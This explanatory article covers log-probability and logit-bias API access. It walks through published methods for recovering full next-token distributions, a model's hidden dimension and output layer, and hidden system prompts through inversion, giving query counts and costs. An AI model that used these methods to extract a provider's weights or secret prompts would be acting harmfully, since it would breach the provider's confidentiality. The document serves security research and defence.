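# Top-k log-probabilities and logit bias as an intermediate tier of model access

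## What a next-token distribution is and which parts of it an API can return

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Software then draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most people see only the resulting text. Companies sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the company's servers. Some of these APIs also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position and let the customer raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens.

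Developers can use this partial access to see how close a model came to giving another answer. Rivals can use the same numbers to work out parts of the model's design or to train a copy. Auditors want it because it lets them measure a model's behaviour in finer detail than text allows, without the provider having to hand over the model.

### From hidden vector to probabilities

The last steps of the calculation are short, and nearly all current language models share them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, describe the usual arrangement. A neural network reads the text so far and condenses it into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The length $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. The output layer, a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the hidden vector into one raw score per token.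 These scores are the logits:

$$z = Wh$$

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA models, which have hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

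$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to 1. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is $e$, or about 2.72, times as likely. The log-probability (logprob) is the natural logarithm of the same number:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means one chance in two, and −4.6 means about one in a hundred. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole passage is the product of many small numbers, and adding their logarithms is easier and loses less precision than multiplying the numbers themselves.

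Take a toy model with a vocabulary of only five tokens, which has just read "The soup is":

| Token | Logit | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | −0.452 | 0.6364 |
| cold | 2 | −1.452 | 0.2341 |
| ready | 1 | −2.452 | 0.0861 |
| good | 0 | −3.452 | 0.0317 |
| blue | −1 | −4.452 | 0.0117 |

Callers can usually set a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

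$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the distribution is unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits and raises "hot" from 64% to 86%. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps, so "hot" falls to 43% and "blue" rises from 1% to 6%. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software always picks the most likely token.

### What log-probabilities leave undetermined

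Add 10 to all five logits in the table and the probabilities stay exactly the same. Every exponential grows by the factor $e^{10}$, the factor appears above and below the line, and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

So the logits (3, 2, 1, 0, −1) and (13, 12, 11, 10, 9) describe the same distribution, and someone who sees only probabilities cannot tell which set the model computed. The differences between logits can still be recovered, because $\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$. For example, "hot" and "cold" are one point apart in both the logit and log-probability columns. A full set of log-probabilities therefore determines the logits up to a single unknown additive constant.

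Finlayson and colleagues use the centred log-ratio when they need a single version of the logits. They subtract the average log-probability from each entry, so that the entries sum to zero. For the soup example, this gives 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The average covers the whole vocabulary, so a caller with only part of the distribution cannot compute it.

For some purposes the missing constant makes no difference. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method for finding what fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) has changed in a model. The method compares the model's next-token distributions before and after fine-tuning. Because it uses only the ranking of tokens, it works as well on log-probabilities as on logits.

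### The top-k list and its hidden tail

A full distribution over a real vocabulary contains roughly 100,000 numbers for every token of the answer. Most APIs do not return it. Finlayson and colleagues think this is probably because of its size, and that providers may also want to prevent abuse. An API can instead return a top-k list, which gives the log-probabilities of only the $k$ most likely tokens.

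For the soup, the top-2 list consists of "hot" at −0.452 and "cold" at −1.452. The caller turns these back into probabilities, 0.6364 and 0.2341, and adds them up to 0.8705. Since all probabilities sum to 1, the unlisted tokens must share the remaining 0.1295. This remainder is the hidden tail mass:

$$\text{hidden tail mass} = 1 - \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i$$

The caller knows the exact total probability of the unlisted tokens, 0.1295, but not how it divides among "ready", "good" and "blue". None of the three can be more likely than "cold", the last token on the list, which has a probability of 0.2341. That limit doesn't narrow the possibilities here, because any one of the three could have the whole 0.1295 and still be less likely than "cold".

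A list of raw logits would tell the caller less. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, work out how much less. Suppose the API reported only that "hot" has logit 3 and "cold" has logit 2. Each hidden token could then have any logit up to 2, and the tail could be anything from nothing up to

$$\frac{3e^2}{e^3 + e^2 + 3e^2} \approx 0.447$$

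Log-probabilities settle the matter because the softmax has already divided by the sum over all tokens, the unlisted ones included.

The size of the tail varies a great deal in practice. Nie and colleagues measured it on a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which they had trained on school mathematics problems. Over 3,200 positions, the 20 most likely tokens left out 0.176 of the probability on average. With raw logits, the corresponding upper limit averaged 0.908, which barely constrains the total.

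The tokens left off a top-k list can matter even when their combined probability is small. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) examined top-32 lists from a teacher model used to train a student model. The student's decision to call an outside tool depended on a token that was on the list for only 0.4% of 500 prompts, even though the lists held 99.99% of the probability. Short lists also make models harder to compare. *Diff Mining* points out that two models' top-5 lists may share few tokens or none.

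### Logit bias

A logit bias is a number that the caller asks the API to add to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. In vLLM, widely used software for running language models on one's own machines, the sampling code adds the bias first and divides by the temperature afterwards. With bias $b_i$ on token $i$, and zero for every token the caller does not name, the chance of drawing a token is

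$$p_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + b_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + b_j)/T}}$$

Here is the soup again at temperature 1, with a bias of +4 on "good":

| Token | Biased logit | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | −1.445 | 0.2359 |
| cold | 2 | −2.445 | 0.0868 |
| ready | 1 | −3.445 | 0.0319 |
| good | 4 | −0.445 | 0.6411 |
| blue | −1 | −5.445 | 0.0043 |

"Good" has gone from 3% to 64%, and its odds against any other token have grown by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. The probabilities of the other four tokens have all shrunk by the same factor, so "hot" is still 2.72 times as likely as "cold". The top-2 list is now "good" followed by "hot". It includes a token that the first list left out, and callers can use this effect to read probabilities beyond the original list.

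OpenAI's chat API allows biases from −100 to 100, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. A bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits, which in practice forces the token, while a bias of −100 bans it.

Most uses of logit bias are mundane. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a model completes "Once upon a" while a bias of −100 keeps it from writing "time". The ban needs two entries because "time" with a space in front is a different token from "time" without one. The model can still write the word with different capitalization or as a string of smaller pieces, and banning a piece of a word also affects every other word that contains that piece. Milder values make a word more or less likely without banning it. The same page suggests +5 to make "microwave" more likely in a sentence about reheating soup, and a lower value if the model starts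 repeating it. Developers can also keep the model from stopping at a given point by banning the token that marks the end of a text, as OpenAI's *Create completion* shows for an older interface.

Callers also commonly use logit bias to restrict an answer to a few labels. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is there a way to assign a logit bias to words*, a user wanted the sentence "I went to the" to end only in "supermarket", "banana" or "chair". If each label is a single token, the caller can give all of them a bias of +100. Equal biases preserve the labels' relative odds. With +100 on both "hot" and "cold", the toy model picks "hot" 73% of the time and "cold" 27%, and the probability of the other three tokens falls to almost zero. Because the bias applies at every position, the model will keep writing labels unless the caller caps the answer at one token. Labels of several tokens need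 more elaborate tools. vLLM has separate settings for a list of allowed tokens and a list of banned words.

Whether an API computes log-probabilities before or after adding the bias makes a large difference to what the bias reveals. Carlini and colleagues describe APIs that compute them after, as in the table above. By default, vLLM instead reports values from the model's raw output, before bias and temperature. The list would then still show "good" at 3% while the model wrote it 64% of the time. The server's operator can switch to the adjusted values. A user can find out which convention an API follows by sending the same prompt with and without a bias and comparing the lists.

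### Generated text and supplied text

So far the distribution has stood at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write. In fact the model computes one at every position of the text it reads. This gives an API two different things to report. Log-probabilities of generated tokens concern the text the model wrote. Prompt log-probabilities concern text the caller supplied: for each token in it, the probability that the model gave this token after reading the ones before. In both cases the log-probability of a passage $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the sum over its tokens:

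$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Log-probabilities for generated tokens can be used to score the model's answer and its closest alternatives. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) has a model sort news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion who plays in a symphony orchestra, the model answered "Art", with a probability of 97.23%. "Sports" came next at 1.39%, and the remaining 1.38% was spread over tokens the API did not return. A developer could accept answers above some threshold and send the others to a person. A program that scores a long answer by adding up its tokens' log-probabilities needs to check for −9999, the placeholder OpenAI returns when a generated token is not among the 20 most likely. If the program includes that value, the total will be meaningless.

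Prompt log-probabilities can score any text, including text the model would never have written. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) describes several uses. Linguists give a model two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and check that the correct one gets the higher probability; one such test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs. Standard benchmark software scores multiple-choice answers similarly, by comparing the log-probabilities of the options instead of asking the model to write one out. Katz's own method gives the model a question with a rating scale, stops just before the rating, and reads the log-probability of each number from 1 to 5, which shows which rating the model favours and how sharply. A known weakness of all such comparisons is that "Paris" and "PARIS" are different tokens, so they split the probability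 of what a reader would call one answer.

If the candidates are single tokens, as on a rating scale, the caller can also score them from a top-k list for the first generated token, provided the list includes them all. But scoring a 500-token essay this way would take 500 requests, each with one more token of the essay in the prompt. Wherever the essay's next token was not on the list, the caller would learn only an upper limit on its probability.

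The same division appears in *Proxy Confidence* (2026), which uses a second model to judge the actions of a first model whose log-probabilities are unavailable. One score comes from asking the second model whether the action is correct and reading the log-probability of its reply, which works with any chat API that returns log-probabilities for generated tokens. The other scores need an API that can evaluate text the caller provides. Software for running models oneself tends to have separate settings for the two. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, for instance, has one option for the logits of the prompt and another for those of the generated text.

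### Levels of access

These features form a rough order, from least to most revealing. The toy model shows what the caller gets at each level:

| Level | What the caller gets | For "The soup is" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The token drawn | hot |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The $k$ likeliest tokens and their log-probabilities | hot −0.452, cold −1.452 |
| Top-k with logit bias | The same list after changes the caller chooses | with +4 on "good": good −0.445, hot −1.445 |
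| Full distributions | A log-probability for every token | all five values |
| Weights | The model's own parameters | $W$, $h$ and every step before them |

A caller who receives only text can estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. But it takes about 2,300 requests to estimate the probability of "hot" to within one percentage point (one standard error), and "blue" appears only once in every 86 requests on average. A top-2 list gives the probability of "hot" in a single request. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists this among the main reasons for giving outside evaluators log-probabilities. The gain is greatest when the answer is one token long. If a correct answer can take many forms, evaluators still have to sample.

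Charnock and colleagues use a coarser, three-step scale: black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (limited access to internals) and white-box access (full access, including the ability to retrain the model as one likes). They class both log-probabilities and full logits as grey-box access, but they also include viewing the model's activations and fine-tuning it on one's own data, both of which go well beyond the middle rows of the table. They also note a risk to the provider of grey-box access, since log-probabilities can reveal architectural details such as the hidden dimension.

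The order is not strict either. Carlini and colleagues consider an API that fits none of the rows because it accepts a logit bias but returns no log-probabilities. The caller can shift the logits and see which token the model outputs, but gets only text back.

With full distributions, the caller no longer has to guess the probabilities of unlisted tokens, but still depends on the provider's server and cannot see how the model arrived at its logits. Having the weights removes both limits. A person who has downloaded an open model can run it in vLLM, set the number of log-probabilities to −1, and get log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position in both the prompt and the answer.

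## How logit bias lets a caller read the probability of any token

A caller who can add a bias can choose which tokens appear on a top-k list. In the soup example, a bias of +4 put "good" on the top-2 list with a log-probability of −0.445, from which the caller can calculate the original value of −3.452. The caller can get the full distribution by repeating this for every token in the vocabulary.

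The calculation works only if the API computes log-probabilities after adding the bias. OpenAI's API did this until Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to the company, which then stopped the bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities.

### Comparing a token with a reference token

Take a prompt whose most likely next token is $R$, and suppose the caller wants to know about some other token $i$. The caller adds a bias $B$ to token $i$ alone, large enough to lift it onto the list, and reads off the log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$. Each of them is a logit minus the same quantity $S$, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials over all tokens:

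$$y_i = z_i + B - S, \qquad y_R = z_R - S$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $S$, which the caller does not know:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Suppose that $z_R = 5$, $z_i = 1$ and $B = 10$. The bias raises the logit of token $i$ to 11, so its log-probability is 6 higher than that of $R$. The formula gives 6 − 10 = −4, which equals $z_i - z_R$. Carlini and colleagues describe this method, but the formula printed in their paper has the sign of $B$ reversed. With the same numbers, it gives $z_R - z_i$ as −16 instead of 4.

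To turn the difference into a log-probability, the caller needs one more request, without any bias, to learn $\log p_R$:

$$\log p_i = \log p_R + y_i - y_R - B$$

For "good" in the soup example, this is −0.452 − 0.445 + 1.445 − 4 = −3.452, the value in the original table.

If the API returns the top $k$ tokens, the caller can bias $k - 1$ tokens in one request and leave the last place for $R$. A full distribution over a vocabulary of $v$ tokens therefore takes $v/(k-1)$ calls, or 25,000 when $v$ is 100,000 and $k$ is 5. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that 4,096 such distributions from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512, or about 12 cents each. After that, each further distribution takes only about 800 calls, because the hidden dimension limits how freely the model's logits can vary.

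Carlini and colleagues also found a way to read several positions in one request. The caller gives a large bias to a token $x$ and a smaller one to the four tokens of interest. The model then repeats $x$, and the top-5 list at every position contains $x$ and those four tokens. An answer of $m$ tokens gives four logits at each of $m$ positions, so the number of requests per logit falls from 1/4 to $1/(4m)$.

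### Doing without the reference token

The reference token takes up one place on every list. A different formula makes that place available for a new token, which reduces the cost to $v/k$ calls, or 20,000 in the example above. The caller adds the same bias $\beta$ to $k$ tokens and gets back their biased probabilities $p'$. Finlayson and colleagues show that the original probability of each one is

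$$p_i = \frac{p'_i}{e^{\beta}\left(1 - \sum_j p'_j\right) + \sum_j p'_j}$$

where the sums run over the $k$ biased tokens. The term in brackets is the hidden tail mass of the biased distribution. With a bias of +6 on both "good" and "blue", their probabilities become 0.6931 and 0.2550, and the tail is 0.0519. The formula then gives 0.0317 for "good", as it should.

With a bias of 100, however, the tail would be about $10^{-42}$. A computer that keeps sixteen digits rounds the sum of the listed probabilities to exactly 1, and the tail is lost. A smaller bias avoids this but may not lift an unlikely token onto the list. When Carlini and colleagues tried their own version of this method, they had to repeat requests with adjusted biases, and it ended up slower and less precise than the reference method. They mention a workaround by Chiu, which starts with a small bias across the whole vocabulary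 and raises it only for tokens that have not yet appeared.

The same request can also produce different answers. Finlayson and colleagues observed this in OpenAI's API and suggested that several copies of the model were running on different hardware and giving slightly different results. A caller who combined $\log p_R$ from one copy with $y_i$ and $y_R$ from another would calculate the wrong probability.

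Their correction leaves the two most likely tokens unbiased. Biasing other tokens lowers both of their log-probabilities by the same amount, so the gap between them stays fixed and shows which copy answered. If "hot" and "cold" are 1.000 apart in some answers and 1.003 apart in others, the caller can sort the answers by copy. Each call then covers only $k - 2$ new tokens, and with $n$ copies it takes $nv/(k-2)$ calls on average to complete the distribution of one copy, or about 133,000 calls with four copies.

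### When the API shows only the top token, or no log-probabilities

Suppose the API returns the log-probability of the most likely token and nothing else, and that the only bias it accepts is −1. The caller can still measure any other token, because making that token less likely makes the top token slightly more likely. Let $y$ be the top token's log-probability without a bias, and $y'$ its log-probability after a bias of −1 on token $i$. Carlini and colleagues derive

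$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{e^{-1} - 1}$$

In the soup example, a bias of −1 on "good" raises the probability of "hot" from 0.6364 to 0.6494, and the formula again gives 0.0317 for "good". The method takes one call per token, plus one call without a bias. It is imprecise for very unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a million, the same bias changes the top token's log-probability by only 0.0000006, which rounding can easily hide.

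An API that returns only text can be made to give up the same numbers more slowly. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, set the temperature to zero and look for the smallest bias that changes which token the model writes. That bias equals the gap between the two logits. For "good", which is 3 points behind "hot", the search might run as follows:

| Bias on "good" | Model writes | The gap lies between |
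|---|---|---|
| 5 | good | 0 and 5 |
| 2.5 | hot | 2.5 and 5 |
| 3.75 | good | 2.5 and 3.75 |
| 3.125 | good | 2.5 and 3.125 |

Each call halves the range, so narrowing it from 100 to 0.000001 takes 27 calls per token, or about 2.7 million calls for a vocabulary of 100,000. Finlayson and colleagues give 800,000 for the same settings, but that number comes from a base-10 logarithm, and halving requires base 2.

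Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests needed by biasing many tokens in each one (OpenAI allowed up to 300). If the model outputs token $j$, then no other token has a higher biased logit than $j$, so a single answer yields hundreds of inequalities. A program combines them into an upper and lower limit for each logit and uses these limits to choose the next set of biases. The search works best when every token in the batch has a roughly equal chance of being the output, since an answer the caller could have predicted adds no information.

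They tested all of these methods by comparing recovered logits with the true ones. Precision is the average number of bits on which the two agree, and the last column applies their query rates to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens:

| Method | Log-probabilities shown | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries per full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
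| No reference token | top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Change in the top token | top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Search, one token at a time | none | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Search, many tokens, biases at the middle of each range | none | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Search, many tokens, balanced chances | none | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

With the log-probabilities hidden, a caller can thus still get a full distribution, but needs about fifteen times as many queries. A better search could not reduce that number much. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits of information, so if the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, any method needs at least 3.0 queries per logit to reach 18 bits. The best search in the table uses 3.7.

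None of these methods recovers the additive constant in the logits, and no method could in exact arithmetic. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) also recovers the constant, by exploiting rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. Rounding can therefore erase a tiny difference between two logits just above 32 that would be preserved just below it.

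Chen and Gong compare the logits (30, 28) with (29.875, 27.875), which give identical probabilities. The caller adds 2 to the first token and slightly more than 4 to the second. With the first pair of logits, both sums round to exactly 32, and the software's rule for ties may choose the first token. With the second pair, the sums stay below 32, where rounding preserves the small difference, and the second token wins. A sequence of such tests recovers two logits exactly in at most 52 queries if the model computes the same logits each time and the caller knows roughly what range they fall in. The method worked on all 128 test inputs to a small Qwen3 model in each of three common serving programs, including vLLM. In their experiments, subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias removed the leak.

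### Recovering a hidden prompt from its distribution

Companies that build products on a language model often put their own instructions before the user's text, and many keep those instructions secret. Morris and colleagues devised their bias search to recover these hidden prompts. The next-token distribution depends on all of the preceding text, and they wanted to know whether a program could reconstruct that text from the distribution.

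They first checked how long traces of a word persist. In each of 100 Wikipedia passages, they replaced one word near the beginning with a synonym and compared the model's distributions with and without the change. Later in a passage, the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) could fall to zero while many of the stored digits still differed. KL divergence is weighted mostly toward likely tokens, and much of the remaining information was in the unlikely ones.

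For the main experiment, Morris and colleagues collected 2.33 million instructions and recorded the distribution that Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, produced after each one. They then trained a second model, the inverter, to reconstruct the instruction from the distribution. The inverter was T5-base, a text model with 222 million parameters. Because T5 takes a sequence of words as input, they split the 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 blocks and converted each block into a vector that took the place of a word.

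The inverter reproduced 26.6% of the instructions it had not seen word for word from the basic Llama-2 model's probabilities, and 23.4% from the chat version's. Many of the failures were close. For example, the inverter reconstructed a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* as one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. A comparison inverter, trained on the chat model's text instead of its probabilities, reproduced no instruction exactly.

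Asking the model for its prompt sometimes worked better than using the inverter. The most effective of 20 such requests recovered 36.5% of the prompts word for word from the basic model, but none from the chat model, which had instructions to keep its prompt secret. The inverter was therefore most useful against models trained to follow such instructions, because it does not need the model to comply with a request.

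The inverter did worse outside its training conditions. Exact recovery from the chat model fell to 8.2% on a separate set of programming requests and 6.6% on a set of conversations written to test helpfulness and harmlessness. An inverter trained on the 7B chat model had a token F1 (a score for how many of the right tokens it finds) of 76 on that model, but about 43 on the 13B and 70B versions. When Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts, the inverter recovered 76% to 87% of countries but at most 6% of first names and 2% of surnames.

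An ordinary top-k list would not have been enough for this attack. In a smaller version of the experiment, the inverter scored 38.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 100, when it had the full distribution. With only the 1,000 most likely tokens, which held 98% of the probability on average, the score fell to 21.4. With the top 10 it was 4.6, no better than with a single token. The attack also needs the probabilities of less likely tokens, which callers of a commercial API could get only through logit bias.

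Attacking a closed model this way would also be expensive, because collecting 2.33 million training examples at 25,000 calls per distribution would take about 58 billion calls. Morris and colleagues ran Llama-2 themselves and could read every distribution directly, except in one experiment that simulated a restricted API. An inverter trained on an open model would not need those calls, but the poor results on larger Llama-2 models suggest that it would not work well on a closed one.

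Morris and colleagues recommend returning only text and fixing the temperature at zero, which they call the only foolproof protection. This is foolproof only if the provider also removes logit bias, because their own search works on text generated at temperature zero.

### Using more of the answer

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) made the attack cheaper and more accurate. Its method, PILS, uses the distributions at many positions of the answer instead of only the first. This helps because a model given a long request may not address the last part until well into the answer, so the early distributions may contain few clues about that part.

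Reading many full distributions would be very expensive, so PILS uses the fact that a model's hidden dimension limits its possible outputs. Slightly more log-probabilities than the hidden dimension are enough to represent the whole distribution. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues put the requirement at about 4,600 log-probabilities per position instead of 100,277. They could therefore read 21 positions for less than one position cost with the earlier method.

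They trained the same kind of inverter on the same collection of instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered word for word. The middle column is a method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov that uses only the text of the model's answers:

| Test prompts | One distribution | Text of answers | PILS, 64 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 23.4 | 21.1 | 51.1 |
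| Programming requests | 8.2 | 16.9 | 60.5 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness conversations | 6.6 | 1.2 | 13.0 |

The improvement comes from the additional positions. When Nazir and colleagues limited PILS to one position, it recovered 24.3% of the first set, about the same as the earlier method. The best results use all 64 positions, which would require nearly three times as many log-probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo as one uncompressed distribution.

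Newer models may be harder to invert. With 32 positions, PILS recovered 45.4% of instructions from Llama 2 Chat but only 32.6% from Llama 3 Instruct, which Nazir and colleagues tentatively attribute to more thorough safety training. PILS also did poorly on system messages, the secret instructions that companies most want to protect. Its token F1 was 38 and 34 on two collections of them, compared with 89 on ordinary instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44, so the inverter found some of the right words but was still far from reproducing the messages.

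PILS also transfers poorly to other models. An inverter trained on Llama 2 had a token F1 of 38 on Mistral 7B Instruct, while the text-based method reached 61. Nazir and colleagues suspect that their inverter learns quirks of one model's probabilities, while an inverter given only text has to learn more general clues.

A provider can block PILS by removing logit bias, but that does not make prompts safe. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one text answer and no probabilities. It has the target model generate text, reverses the token order, and trains a new model on the result to predict the previous token instead of the next. Given an answer, the new model generates text backwards to reach a prompt that could have produced it. The goal is somewhat looser than exact recovery, since any prompt that leads to a similar answer counts as a success.

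Some attackers also have access to the weights. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that companies such as Qwen and DeepSeek publish their model weights and also run the models as public services. An attacker trying to recover a hidden prompt from such a service can study the same model on their own computer, regardless of what the API withholds.

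## Recovering a model's hidden dimension and output layer

PILS can work from a small part of each distribution because a model's output layer restricts which distributions the model can produce. The same restriction lets a caller work out the hidden dimension and most of the output layer without seeing any weights.

### Why logits vary in so few ways

If $w_1, \dots, w_d$ are the columns of the output layer $W$, the logits are a sum of these columns, weighted by the entries of the hidden vector $h$:

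$$z = Wh = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_d w_d$$

Each column holds one number per token, or about 100,000 numbers for GPT-4. The columns stay the same for every prompt, and only the $d$ weights $h_1, \dots, h_d$ change. So although each list of logits has about 100,000 entries, all the lists a model can produce lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. Similarly, a flat tabletop has only two dimensions in a three-dimensional room.

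With log-probabilities, the caller first subtracts each list's average from its entries. This has the same effect as subtracting each column's average from that column of $W$, so the lists still span at most $d$ dimensions.

### Counting dimensions with singular values

Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Its output layer is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

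Three prompts, A, B and C, lead to the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The caller sees only the log-probabilities:

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | −0.820 | −0.820 | −0.145 |
| cold | −0.820 | −2.820 | −2.145 |
| ready | −2.820 | −0.820 | −4.145 |
| good | −2.820 | −2.820 | −6.145 |

The averages are −1.820, −1.820 and −3.145. Subtracting them gives (1, 1, −1, −1) for A, (1, −1, 1, −1) for B and (3, 1, −1, −3) for C. The list for C is now twice the list for A plus the list for B, so it adds no new direction, and the caller concludes that the hidden dimension is two. Without the subtraction, no combination of the lists for A and B would give the list for C, and the caller would count three dimensions.

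The usual way to find such relationships among thousands of lists is singular value decomposition. The caller puts the centred lists side by side in a matrix, and the decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how far the lists extend in that direction. The number of singular values above zero is the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions. For the toy model, the singular values are 4.90, 2.00 and 0.

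In a real model, the surplus singular values are tiny instead of zero, because the server calculates with rounded numbers. Carlini and colleagues therefore divide each singular value by the next one and look for the largest ratio. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of substantial singular values grew with each new prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stayed there, so a drop appeared only with more than 2,048 prompts. A caller who doesn't know the dimension can keep adding prompts until a drop appears. LLaMA 7B gave the same result with 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, so storing the weights less precisely does not hide the drop.

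The caller can use any selection of tokens somewhat larger than the hidden dimension instead of the whole vocabulary, as long as they take the averages over the same selection. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, this means collecting about 17 million log-probabilities instead of 410 million.

### Results on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models whose hidden dimensions they could check. For five of them, including LLaMA 65B with 8,192 dimensions, the estimate was exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the method estimated 757.

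To find out why, they examined the model's hidden vectors directly over 10,000 prompts and found only 757 different directions. When they ran the model at higher precision, all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. The method had correctly counted the dimensions the model was noticeably using. It therefore gives a lower limit on the hidden dimension, although this limit was nearly equal to the actual dimension in every larger model they tried.

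They then applied the method to five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five answers were correct, but asked them not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
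| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The prices are from early 2024, before OpenAI changed its API. The last column contains estimates because Carlini and colleagues extracted the output layers of only ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights.

A caller can use the same data to tell whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Most models use one of these to rescale the hidden vector just before the output layer. LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's average, which removes one dimension, but a fixed vector that the model adds afterwards usually hides the loss. If the caller subtracts the average output over all prompts, the fixed vector cancels and the measured dimension falls by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in GPT-2, Pythia, ada and babbage, but not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm.

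Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 distributions from the 0125 version and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They nevertheless guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, arguing that designers traditionally choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only make the count too high. For example, 504 corrupted distributions would make a model with 4,096 dimensions look like one with 4,600.

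The argument from powers of two is weak because other models have hidden dimensions that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536), GPT-2 XL (1,600) and two of the LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). A dimension of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the measurement without any corrupted lists. On the Pythia models that Finlayson and colleagues used to check their method, the drop came exactly at the known hidden dimension. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) is more cautious and lists 4,650 as an upper limit. Outsiders cannot check either figure against the confirmed numbers, which are unpublished and belong to other versions of the model.

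### Estimating a model's size from its width

The hidden dimension is also called the width of the model, and it gives a rough idea of the number of parameters. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer has about $4d^2$ parameters in its attention block and $8d^2$ in its feed-forward block. With $L$ layers, the total is roughly

$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

plus the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back. A width of 4,096 gives about 201 million parameters per layer. The singular values contain no information about the number of layers, so the caller has to guess it. The total would be 4.8 billion parameters for 24 layers, 6.4 billion for 32 and 9.7 billion for 48.

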